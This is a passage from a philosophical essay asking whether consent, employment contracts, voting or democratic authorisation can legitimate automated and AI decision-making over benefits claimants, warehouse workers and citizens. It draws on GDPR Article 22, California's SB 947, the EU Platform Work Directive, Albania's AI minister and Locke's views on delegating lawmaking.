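If she could opt out of AI decisions without leaving the state, she would not have to move. People who opted out of the state altogether would still enjoy its protection while others paid for it. This narrower opt-out would avoid that problem, because a claimant who asks for a human decision still has to obey the law and repay the 900 dollars if the caseworker finds that she owes it. The state could undermine this option by charging for the caseworker. Klosko sees "an element of extortion" in withholding services from people who refuse to consent while still taxing them for those services. The same objection would apply to a fee for human decisions if the claimant's taxes already paid for the benefits system.

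Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to such an opt-out. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

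The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score. So an organisation cannot escape the rule by calling the system's output advice. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. Under that reading, a customer who says nothing has not agreed to an automated decision, and a company that relies on her consent must get it explicitly.

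Article 22 gives the claimant in the Benefits Office less protection than it gives the borrower. A state can pass a law authorising automated decisions on benefits, and the article then requires only "suitable measures" to protect her rights and interests. The state that wants to automate also decides much of what those measures will be. Even where the article guarantees human intervention, that intervention may come only after the system has decided, which is less than a right to have a person decide from the start.

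The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision, so a bank could no longer be told that automation was unnecessary because its staff could do the job. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since a draft of their first compromise text left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

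In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. A summary of the GDPR changes in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not mention automated decisions, which fits with the Council having dropped the amendment but does not prove it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. If the Commission's wording survives, it will mainly affect people dealing with banks, insurers and other companies, because a benefits agency can already rely on the exception for decisions that the law authorises.

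## Whether taking a job is consent to management by algorithm

Employment looks like a better case for consent than residence. Nobody is born an employee. Unlike the sleeping man on Hume's ship, a worker applies for the job, signs a contract and can resign. An employer who hands decisions to an AI system could argue:

1. When a worker signs, she promises to follow the employer's instructions in return for a wage.
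2. The employer may choose how to arrive at those instructions.
3. Using an AI system is one way of arriving at them.
4. So she has promised to accept what the system decides, until she resigns.

The first premise is true of most jobs. Whether the second is true depends on what people agree to when they agree to take orders.

### The zone of acceptance

The economist Herbert Simon gave an influential account of what an employee agrees to in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). Unlike someone selling a table, who knows exactly what she is giving up, an employee lets the employer decide later which tasks she will do. Simon explained that she doesn't much mind which of a certain range of tasks she gets, and that the employer is willing to pay for the right to choose because he can't yet tell which ones he will need. Simon called this range her area or zone of acceptance,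 and she has not agreed to obey orders outside it.

In the Warehouse, an AI system sets shifts, pay and dismissals, but only the shifts fit this description. A shift is an order about what the worker does, so it can fall inside the zone. Pay is what she gets for accepting orders. If the employer could change it at will, she would have agreed to obey without knowing what she would be paid, so a system that sets pay needs its own contract term, such as a bonus scheme with stated limits. Dismissal ends the arrangement, and the employer's power to dismiss comes from the notice terms and employment law. A worker who promises to work whatever shifts come up has not thereby agreed to whatever method the employer uses to choose whom to dismiss.

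Even shift changes that the contract allows can make a job worse than a worker expected. Simon's worker decides what wage to accept by guessing how the employer will use his discretion, and Simon noted that she would accept a lower wage if she trusted him to consider her interests. Suppose the contract lets the Warehouse change a shift at a day's notice, and each change is as bad for a worker as losing twenty dollars. A human manager who has to phone everyone changes one shift in ten, so she loses an average of two dollars a shift. The AI system replans every night and changes half of them, which raises the average loss to ten dollars. The contract allows every change, but a worker who used to be five dollars a shift better off than in her next choice of job is now three dollars a shift worse off.

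Better technology can make this worse. If an employer wants the lowest possible costs, an intent-aligned system will exercise all the discretion that busy managers used to leave unused.

### Two workers

Ruth joined the Warehouse when supervisors made the decisions. Karim joined last month, and his contract names the system, which sets his shifts, calculates a bonus of up to a tenth of his pay, and can dismiss him without anyone reviewing the case.

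Ruth agreed to follow reasonable instructions from whoever the Warehouse put in charge. It did not need her permission to hire a new supervisor, and it probably doesn't need her permission to use scheduling software. If the system gives her the kind of shift she has always worked and she stays at home, she is breaking her word. But she did not agree to nightly replanning, or to a dismissal that no person has looked at. Her contract never promised her a human manager either, so she may have no contractual right to one. That doesn't show that she agreed to do without one, which the Warehouse needs to show if its argument rests on consent.

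The Warehouse might then announce the system and add that anyone who keeps coming to work accepts it. Courts sometimes accept this reasoning. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that a company could end a job-security policy after reasonable notice, and that employees who stayed had accepted the new terms. Under Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, the weak point is that Ruth can refuse only by losing her job. Unlike the benefits agency, though, the Warehouse may not be withholding anything it owes her, because Ruth usually has no right to keep the same job on the same terms for ever.

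A worker who stays after a clear announcement that an algorithm will manage her gives some evidence of consent, but how much depends on what she would lose by leaving. If she could get a similar job next week, staying is close to agreement. If she is fifty-eight and would lose her seniority and health insurance, staying mostly shows that she needs the job.

Karim's case is simpler because he consented expressly. If the Warehouse told him how often the system makes mistakes and how he could appeal, he cannot complain that no person reviewed his dismissal. He can still complain if the system dismissed him for a theft he didn't commit, since he agreed only to the procedure. He also didn't agree to a different system that the Warehouse might buy next year, unless he signed a clause covering replacements. If he did sign one, he would know little more than Ruth does about what he had accepted.

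Neither of them has agreed to anything permanent. Their duty to follow the system's orders ends when they leave, so even if the Warehouse could never go back to human managers, it would have only its current workers' consent.

### Whether having few options spoils a choice

Karim may have signed because every other employer in town uses a similar system. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when other people's actions limit your options, your choice is still voluntary as long as they had a right to act as they did.

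Nozick imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all rank one another in the same order as marriage partners. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or stay single. Each would have preferred someone else, but Nozick thought they still married voluntarily, because everyone before them was entitled to choose as they did. He said the same about a worker who must choose between an unpleasant job and starvation. On this view, Karim's signature is valid if the other employers were within their rights to automate.

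G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, objected that Nozick's view makes freedom depend on other people's rights in a strange way. If a court rightly sends a burglar to prison, the guards have a right to lock the door, so it would follow that nobody is forcing the burglar to stay in his cell.

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen accepts that an individual worker may be free to leave. He describes ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could pick it up, open the door and go, but the door lets out only one person and then locks for good. Each person is free to leave because none of the others is trying to, but the ten together are not free, because nine must remain whatever they do.

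Suppose the Warehouse has two hundred workers, and nearby firms with human managers have six vacancies. The employer can truthfully tell any one worker that she could leave, but not that all of them could. Unlike the residents in the example of ten states, each worker here has a way out until others fill the vacancies.

How this affects consent is less clear. Each person consents for herself, so if Ruth could have had one of the six jobs and didn't want it, her colleagues' predicament doesn't make her choice any less her own. Cohen's argument therefore doesn't refute the employer's claim about Ruth, but it does defeat the claim that, since anyone could have left, everyone who remains has accepted the system. Once six people have taken the vacancies, the other 194 have no such job to go to, and the employer can no longer cite those jobs as evidence that they stay willingly.

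The number of people in this position depends on how widely employers use such systems. The best evidence is *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, a 2025 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Managers generally thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that they couldn't follow the tools' reasoning, or that the tools did too little to protect workers' health.

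These figures include ordinary scheduling software and tools that only advise a manager, so they do not show that most firms let software dismiss people. A 2025 ResumeBuilder survey comes closer to that question. *SB 947* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that unions and their allies quoted the survey in support of a California bill. In the survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about staff, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers, let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder is a website for job-seekers, not a research institute, so this is weak evidence. If it is roughly right, most workers can still find an employer who doesn't let AI decide alone, but far fewer can find one who doesn't use AI for these decisions at all.

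### The employer as a government

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks the usual emphasis on the freedom to quit is misplaced. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is a private government when those who take the orders have no say in it and cannot hold it to account. She argues that most American workplaces are private governments, and that workers' freedom to quit doesn't change this, just as Italians' freedom to emigrate didn't stop Mussolini from being a dictator.

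She also argues that workers rarely negotiate the employer's authority. American law lets most employers dismiss people for almost any reason, and a worker who signs accepts powers that legislators and judges designed. If so, signing is weaker evidence of consent than it seems, because other people decided how far the employer's authority extends.

Management by algorithm fits Anderson's description well. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. The Warehouse's system does all three when it sets a packing rate, measures each worker against it and dismisses those who fall short.

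The economist Tyler Cowen replied, in a comment in Anderson's book, that firms have to compete for workers and that changing jobs is much easier than changing countries. He is right about many workers, particularly skilled ones, but he assumes that the next employer will be different. If several warehouses buy the same system from the same vendor, a worker who quits one may get the same shifts and targets at another, and if the system rated her badly, it may also screen her application. Competition between employers then protects her less than it would if each had its own managers.

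Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have fewer reasonable alternatives, so if only consent can make these systems legitimate, these people are the most likely to be subject to illegitimate ones.

### Rules that treat a signature as insufficient

European regulators have long doubted that employees can consent freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that an employee is unlikely to be able to refuse her employer's request to use her data without fearing the consequences. It allowed exceptions. For example, employees can validly agree to appear in the background of a film shot in their office, provided that anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. This closely resembles the penalty-free refusal in the better version of the Benefits Office. The guidelines cover personal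 data, not the duty to obey, but they make it hard for an employer to rely on the consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) is stricter, at least for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Its preamble states that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data, because workers often have no real choice. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive bans firing by algorithm and requires companies to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing algorithmic systems. Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii* explains that a person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and that the company has two weeks to answer a request for review. The directive also presumes that people are employees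 if the company directs and controls their work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that a contract calling them self-employed matters little if the app in effect manages them.

Errors in these decisions are not rare. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to their accounts through an algorithm's decision, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. The survey is weak evidence about systems as accurate as the one in the Warehouse, but it suggests why workers might want a person to check these decisions.

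Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A few others, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had adopted parts of it. Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft by late November.

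The directive probably would not help Ruth or Karim anyway. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions for a business to count as a platform. One is that the business provides its service at the request of a recipient, as a taxi app does for a passenger. A warehouse with regular staff and an automated manager would be unlikely to qualify.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 30 September 2026 that applies to employers in general. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output wrong or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive a written notice that the system was the main basis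 for the decision. The penalty is 500 dollars per violation.

Karim's contract would not exempt the Warehouse from the law, which has no exception for employees who agree to automated dismissal. But the law protects workers less than the phrase "ban on AI firing" suggests. The person who corroborates a dismissal may use the same data as the system, so a supervisor could read the log of missed targets and approve. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law also doesn't define "primarily relies". The law largely doesn't restrict the use of AI to set shifts and pay.

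Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it would have made employers notify people about even the most innocuous tools. The new law therefore does not require employers to tell workers about a system before using it. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent unjust dismissals, but a worker could first learn of the system from her dismissal letter, and she cannot have consented to it before then.

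### If workers cannot sign the protection away

Employers opposed the California law even in its narrower form. The committee's analysis quotes a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that the law would raise costs, expose small firms to lawsuits over minor missteps, and discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias in decisions about staff. If the Warehouse's system really is more accurate than the supervisors it replaced, sending its decisions back to a supervisor might bring back some of their mistakes and favouritism. The law limits this risk, because the reviewer can block a dismissal the system recommends, but the employer does not have to dismiss a favourite whom the system flagged.

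A rule that workers can't waive also restricts the workers. Karim might be happy to accept automated dismissal for an extra dollar an hour, and a Nozickian would ask why the state should stop him. Nobody need think him incapable of consenting in order to answer. If workers could waive the protection, the Warehouse could put a waiver in every contract. An applicant who refused to sign would lose the job to someone who did, so all two hundred might give it up, for little or no extra pay, even if all of them would rather have kept it. The rule prevents this by taking the question out of individual bargaining. (Whether there are rights that nobody could validly give up, even in fair conditions, is a separate question about inalienable rights.)

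This also explains why the law lets a collective agreement waive the protection when no individual can. The agreement must do so explicitly, cover pay and working conditions, and provide its own protection from algorithmic management. A union can turn down a bad offer without its members losing their jobs to the next applicant, at least while they stick together, so its agreement is better evidence that workers accept the system than two hundred separate signatures. But it is still not the consent of each worker, because a majority can agree to automated dismissal on behalf of colleagues who voted against it and people the Warehouse has yet to hire.

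## Whether voting is consent to government by AI

An elected government that hands decisions to an AI system can claim to act on behalf of a whole country, whereas the union accepts automated dismissal on behalf of only one warehouse. The government's defenders may say that everyone who takes part in elections has agreed to let the winners decide, including whether to delegate.

### Majorities, ballots and quasi-consent

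In sections 95 to 99 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that anyone who joins a society agrees to accept what its majority decides. He reasons that a society has to act together, and could hardly ever do so if it needed everyone's agreement, because illness and business keep some members away and the rest have different opinions. A member who obeyed only the decisions he liked would have given up nothing by joining.

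This seems to contradict Locke's view that only a person's own consent can put her under a government. Simmons suggests the two can be reconciled because the founders all agreed to form a society and let the majority choose its government. A founder who disliked the choice had still consented to the method. Later generations made no such agreement and have to consent for themselves. Locke's argument may therefore explain what a member has agreed to, but it does not show that someone born in the country is a member.

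The political theorist John Plamenatz thought that elections could supply the missing consent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It would be odd to say that people who voted for Smith did not consent to his holding office.
2. People who voted for someone else took part in the same process of choosing who would hold it.
3. So in a free election, everyone who takes part consents to the authority of whoever wins.

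In another book, *Man and Society*, he counted abstaining as "indirect consent" too.

The philosopher Peter Singer offers a version of the argument that does not depend on what voters intend. In *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), he argues that someone who votes voluntarily leads other people to believe she will accept the result. They put up with results they dislike partly because they expect her to do the same. She then has the same obligation as if she had consented, even though she did not. Singer calls this quasi-consent. Similarly, if you let each of your friends buy a round of drinks and go home when your turn comes, they can reasonably complain even though you never promised to buy one.

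If Plamenatz or Singer is right, a claimant in the Benefits Office who voted in the last election has accepted the government's authority to automate her claim, whichever party she voted for.

### What people mean by voting

Simmons replies to Plamenatz that most people register and vote without intending to consent to anything. Voting for Smith usually shows that you approve of Smith, at least compared with Jones, but approval is not consent.

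Research reviewed in Ramelet's *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting* (2020) suggests that voters mean many different things by their votes. Some want to express support for a party or do their civic duty. Many French voters said in 2017 that they had chosen Emmanuel Macron only to keep out Marine Le Pen. Others cast protest votes to frighten the party they normally support. Ramelet uses "consent" for an inner acceptance of being governed, not for an act that creates obligations, so her conclusion that a vote does not reveal consent isn't quite the same as Simmons's. But it helps his argument, because people who use their ballots for such different purposes probably don't share a convention that casting one means consent.

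A state could try to create the convention by printing "I accept the authority of whoever wins" on every ballot paper. Voters would know what they were agreeing to, but anyone who refused would lose her vote. The state owes her a vote anyway, so it would be acting like the benefits agency that pays only people who accept the machine.

The point about intentions doesn't defeat Singer's argument, because other people can rely on a voter to accept the result whatever she intended. He adds that voting would make no sense if nobody ever accepted the results. Ramelet answers that people can have good reasons to vote in an election whose result they would reject, for example to stop a candidate they think should never have been allowed to stand. If a kidnapper let his captives vote on which of two guards would watch them, it would make sense to vote for the kinder guard, and nobody could take the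 vote as a promise not to escape.

Singer seems right that someone who votes in an ordinary election, hopes to win and would insist that the losers obey cannot simply ignore the result when she loses. But how much she owes depends on what the others could reasonably expect her to accept. They could expect her to put up with higher taxes until the next election, but hardly with a law that abolished elections.

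### Against, absent and excluded

People who voted against the winner are the easiest of the remaining cases for Singer, because quasi-consent covers them as participants in the vote. They are a hard case for Plamenatz, who has to say that a person consented to something by trying to prevent it.

Quasi-consent does not apply to abstainers, because they gave nobody a reason to expect anything of them. Plamenatz's indirect consent does, but only because it counts voting for the government, voting against it and staying at home all as consent, which leaves no way to refuse. Under Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, silence counts as consent only when the person could have objected.

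Other people could not vote at all, such as children, most foreign residents and, in some countries, prisoners. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a version of Locke in which people expressly consent mainly by seeking to vote, rather than by voting or swearing an oath. Applying for the right to vote does look more like joining something than casting a ballot does. But applying cannot bind people whom the state would turn away, and being registered is a weak sign of joining where officials register everyone automatically. A foreign resident on disability benefit may depend on the Benefits Office as much as any citizen, but no argument from voting applies to her.

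### A count

In an electorate of 1,000 people with 60 per cent turnout, 600 vote. If 55 per cent of them choose a party whose manifesto includes automating benefit claims, 330 people, or 33 per cent of the electorate, have voted for that party.

Not all of the winning party's voters chose its AI programme. *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2011) points out that voters very rarely get a separate choice on a single policy. Suppose that 60 per cent of the winning party's voters like its AI programme and 20 per cent of the other voters do. That is 198 people from the first group and 54 from the second, or 252 of the 600 voters. The party has won with a programme that 58 per cent of voters do not like, and only about a fifth of the electorate both voted for the party and wanted the policy.

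A referendum on AI delegation alone would avoid this problem. The same 600 voters, with the same opinions, would reject the programme. If it won with 55 per cent, all 330 people in the majority would have chosen AI delegation itself, rather than voting about taxes. If the ballot paper also made clear that a "yes" gave the agency the right to decide the voter's own claims, a "yes" vote would come close to express consent.

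But 270 people would still have thought about the question and said no, and 400 would have said nothing. A referendum shows more precisely what the majority wants, but it also removes any doubt that the minority refused.

### Equal say instead of consent

Many philosophers therefore defend democratic authority without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines democracy partly as making decisions that are "meant to be binding" on all members of a group, which leaves open whether the decisions succeed in binding them. Thomas Christiano argues that they often do, because each person has an equal say. His argument can be put like this:

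1. People disagree about what is just, and everyone is likely to misjudge other people's interests.
2. Everyone has a very important interest in being able to see that others treat her as an equal.
3. When people disagree, a just policy may look like an insult to those who think it unjust, so good policies alone cannot satisfy this interest.
4. Giving everyone an equal vote, and then obeying the result, can satisfy it.
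5. So someone who disobeys a democratic law puts her own judgement above everyone else's and treats them as inferiors.

If this argument works, people who voted against the government and people who chose not to vote are both bound, since they had the same say as everyone else. The argument is much weaker for foreign residents. It also does not support the United Arab Emirates' plan for agentic AI, because voters did not choose the Cabinet that adopted it.

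Daniel Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), accepts that equality can create a duty to obey but rejects Christiano's explanation. He thinks we can respect people's judgement by protecting free speech and giving them a vote, without treating their votes as reasons to do something we believe is wrong. He doesn't think respect for people's autonomy explains the duty either, because a citizen who must obey the majority gives up much of the control over her own life for a tiny share of control over millions of other people's lives.

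Viehoff starts instead from relationships such as friendship and marriage. Friends who are equals do not settle their disagreements by using an advantage one has over the other, such as more money. Fellow citizens also must share rules they disagree about. If they follow a procedure that gives nobody more say than anyone else, they can settle on rules without the powerful imposing theirs. So Viehoff cares most that nobody has a greater say, whereas Christiano cares most that everybody has a positive one.

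This difference matters for AI. Viehoff notes that tossing a coin or drawing lots also treats people equally, and that his argument may extend to such methods. A legislator might then say that an AI system that favoured nobody could have authority too, since all citizens would have the same say in its decisions, namely none. Christiano could resist this simply by pointing out that nobody has a vote. Viehoff could not, but he could still resist it because he also limits democratic authority by justice and by citizens' concern for one another.

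### Where an equal say runs out

Christiano thinks that people should obey majority decisions because doing so treats everyone as an equal, and that this reason also limits a majority's authority. If a majority voted to take the vote away from left-handed people, obeying that law would publicly treat them as inferiors, so the reason for obeying other laws would not apply to it. He thinks the same of laws that take away basic liberties such as freedom of speech.

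This limit does not rule out the Benefits Office. Claimants can still vote, and the legislature they elect can end the arrangement next year. Claimants who opposed automation can campaign to reverse it.

The Charter is different because no later majority can revisit it. A citizen born afterwards will have less say over how she is governed than the people who passed it, however many of her contemporaries agree with her, so an equal say cannot be the reason she should obey. Viehoff's argument does not support the Charter either, because the Charter's system goes on serving the wishes of the legislature that set it up, which gives those legislators a greater say than anyone who comes later.

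A defender of the Charter might point out that democracies already prevent majorities from changing some laws. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its democratic principles. But the Charter takes away the say of future majorities, which is what the German rule prevents. A closer comparison would be a constitution that made one family hereditary rulers for ever.

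Quasi-consent fails at about the same point. Ramelet cites a 2005 cross-national study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people whose side lost an election were less satisfied with their authorities but did not usually lose faith in the system, as long as they thought they could win next time. If the hope of winning next time is part of why people accept a result, voters in an ordinary election have not led anyone to expect that they will accept a result they have no later chance to overturn. In a referendum on the Charter, they would at least know that the decision was final. But an opponent could announce beforehand that she was voting only to stop the Charter, and then nobody could claim to have relied on her to accept the result.

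### Authorising an automated system

Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation is the most promising way to make automated decisions legitimate when consent is unavailable. They object that automated decision systems give a few people power over others who do not have the same power over them. In their view, democracy can correct this if everyone has equal influence over who may use the systems and within what limits. They don't claim that this will make the decisions fairer.

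One objection is that millions of people cannot vote on every system, and electing representatives gives those representatives more influence than everyone else. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a reply from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who is also concerned about some people ranking above others. He argues that representatives need not be superiors if the public chooses them in fair elections, knows which policies it is choosing, and can contest their decisions afterwards. Like Himmelreich, Stone and Mittelstadt would use existing legislatures and regulators.

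Another objection is that the public lacks the expertise to decide how AI is used. One reply is that it doesn't need any. A legislature requires insurers to hold enough capital and forbids them to discriminate, but it does not calculate anyone's premium. Similarly, it could decide what an automated system may be used for and leave the technical choices to engineers. This works less well when a technical choice is also a political one. For example, if a legislature lets a vendor decide how many valid disability claims a system may reject to catch one false claim, the vendor is setting an important part of benefits policy.

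The remaining objection is that rich and well-connected people always have more influence. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees. An imperfect democracy can give a system some legitimacy, and a very unequal one may give it none.

In the Benefits Office case, where the law does not mention AI, the agency could say that the legislature knows about the system and has not stopped it. The legislature's silence is better evidence of agreement than the claimants' silence, because legislators have staff, regular meetings and an easy way to object. In the United Kingdom, some regulations take effect unless Parliament rejects them within about forty days. If the agency had put its plan to the legislature in a similar way, with the error rates and the rules on appeals, the legislature's silence could fairly count as authorisation. If legislators learned of the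 system from a newspaper after it was already running, their silence would be much weaker evidence. Even if the legislature did authorise the system, the claimant would still not have consented to it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

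The appointment was partly a matter of presentation. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained legally answerable. The announcement also came before the system had power over tenders, which Rama said would be transferred in steps. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and said they would take it to the Constitutional Court. Albania's constitution requires a minister to be someone who could stand for parliament, and an AI system cannot. But a court could take away the title without deciding whether officials may let software choose the winners of tenders.

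The vote gives Rama little basis for claiming that Albanians consented to Diella, his AI minister. His party won in May 2025 with just over half the votes on a turnout of less than half, so roughly a quarter of registered voters supported it, and he did not announce Diella's appointment until September. He has a stronger argument from equal say, because an elected parliament approved his government and can remove it. But approving a government does not settle which tenders a system may award, who sets its criteria, or who hears a losing bidder's complaint. Those questions matter even if Diella is incorruptible, because an official can write a tender so that only his cousin's firm qualifies, and the system will then correctly choose it.

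### Letting the public write the rules

Another approach is to give people a say in how the AI behaves. The AI company Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a private company should not choose these principles for everyone else. He proposes that the public in each jurisdiction write them through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that all the most advanced models used there be trained on them.

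This would help with the problem Steingrüber and Baum raised, that somebody has to choose the values engineers align a system with. It would also let a claimant read the principles that are supposed to govern her case. Abiri concedes that written principles do little to explain a particular decision, so the claimant might know the rules and still not know why the system stopped her benefit. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that training on principles works as its developers say.

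Letting the public write an AI's constitution does not show that people have consented to be governed by it. Most people will not take part, and those who join an assembly may see the others reject their proposals. Even someone who wrote every principle herself might think that a human caseworker should apply them. Abiri's proposal concerns how AI systems should behave once they have power, so a public asked only to write the systems' constitution would never have had the chance to refuse them that power. Wide participation might well lead people to believe that the system is legitimate, which is what Abiri means by legitimacy, but that belief would not give them a duty to obey.

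The public's role could be stronger if people also voted on which decisions AI may make, and if later majorities could amend both the constitution and the results of that vote. Authority would then rest on the equal say that Christiano and Viehoff describe. It could bind people who opposed the system, but only as long as they and their successors could vote to change it.

A government might have an AI system work out what people want instead of letting them participate. Language models can already combine thousands of written opinions into statements that most of a group would probably endorse. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think such summaries could help people find common ground but warn against using them to make binding decisions. They argue that a public has no single will for a machine to discover, because what people want depends partly on how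 they are asked and whom they have talked to. Even if a system perfectly predicted how a claimant would vote, she would not have voted or done anything else that could count as agreeing.

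## What representatives may not give away

An election may give representatives authority even over people who voted against them, but that authority may not include the power to hand lawmaking to someone else. A tenant can use a house but has no right to sell it. Likewise, a legislature that passes the Charter might be giving away power that belongs to the people. If so, the people could still give it away themselves. A stronger claim is that even a whole people, voting unanimously, cannot give up governing itself.

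### To make laws, and not to make legislators

Locke argues against legislatures in section 141 of the *Second Treatise of Government*:

1. A legislature has its power only because the people granted it.
2. A delegate has no more power than the grant gave.
3. The people granted a power "to make laws, and not to make legislators".
4. So a legislature cannot pass lawmaking to anyone else.

Suppose a woman asks an estate agent to sell her house. He may send an assistant to show buyers around, but he cannot appoint another firm to manage all her property for life. If he signs such a contract, it doesn't bind her.

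Locke thinks the same of laws made by a substitute legislature. In section 212 he says that people whom the public did not appoint "make laws without authority", and that nobody has to obey them. He calls this a dissolution of the government. Sections 214 to 217 list the ways it can happen. A prince can rule by his own will instead of the law, stop the legislature from meeting or debating freely, or change how elections work without the people's consent. The prince or the legislature can also deliver the people to a foreign power. Society survives and may set up a new legislature. If the Charter belongs on Locke's list, it doesn't bind even the citizens who voted for the legislature, since they voted to choose lawmakers, not to replace lawmakers with something else.

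These citizens would still have duties. Mack points out in *The Essential John Locke* that Locke gives a reason to obey good laws that does not depend on consent, because laws against robbery and murder spell out duties people already have. However, Mack thinks that, on Locke's principles, nobody has to pay for a benefit she never agreed to buy. A citizen under the Charter would therefore have to leave her neighbour's property alone but wouldn't owe the AI system's taxes.

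Locke adds in section 135 that nobody can transfer more power than he has. In his view, a legislature's power is only the combined power that the members of society gave up to it. None of them had arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, so the legislature doesn't have it either and cannot give it to an AI system. Locke's reason is partly religious, since he thought that people belong to the God who made them. Without that belief, people still can't transfer power they lack, but it is less obvious that they lack arbitrary power over their own lives. Section 135 limits what any lawmaker may do, so a Charter that forbade the system to kill, enslave or impoverish anyone could satisfy it and still violate section 141.

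### If the people agree to the handover

Locke would accept that the people can authorise what their representatives cannot. He says in section 141 that the people alone decide who makes the laws, and elsewhere he allows a majority to choose a hereditary monarchy. If the Charter passed in a referendum, the AI system would receive its authority directly from the people.

Locke gives only limited support to the reply that the people could later change their minds. In section 149, he says that a legislature holds its power in trust, and that the people keep a supreme power to remove it if it betrays that trust. But in the last section of the treatise he adds that when people give lawmaking to an assembly and its successors without a time limit, they cannot take it back while that government lasts. They have to wait until the rulers forfeit it. If the people appointed an AI lawmaker permanently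 and it governed well, Locke would give them no right to replace it merely because they now preferred to govern themselves.

Locke distrusted permanent lawmakers. In section 138 of the Second Treatise, he says that when an assembly dissolves, its members become subjects again under the laws they made, while a permanent assembly or a monarch tends to develop interests of its own. An AI system never has to live under its own laws. An intent-aligned system may have no interests of its own, but it follows the intentions of people who do.

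### Agencies that make rules

Legislatures often let other bodies make rules, for example about pollution or the safety of medicines. If section 141 forbids this, most modern governments regularly violate it, which might be a reason to doubt the section.

American lawyers have long argued about this, because the founders of the United States relied heavily on Locke. Some believe the Constitution contains a nondelegation doctrine, a rule that Congress may not delegate legislative power. Mortenson and Bagley (2021) argue in *Delegation at the Founding* that the founders had no such rule. Early Congresses let officials make binding rules about patents, quarantines, embargoes and trade with Native Americans, and the people who had written the Constitution rarely objected. In 1928 the Supreme Court required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. The Court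 has used the doctrine to strike down federal laws in only two cases, both in 1935.

Mortenson and Bagley accept one limit on delegation, that Congress must be able to oversee and control the power it delegates. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress cannot delegate powers that are "strictly and exclusively legislative". They take him to mean that Congress cannot permanently remove itself from lawmaking.

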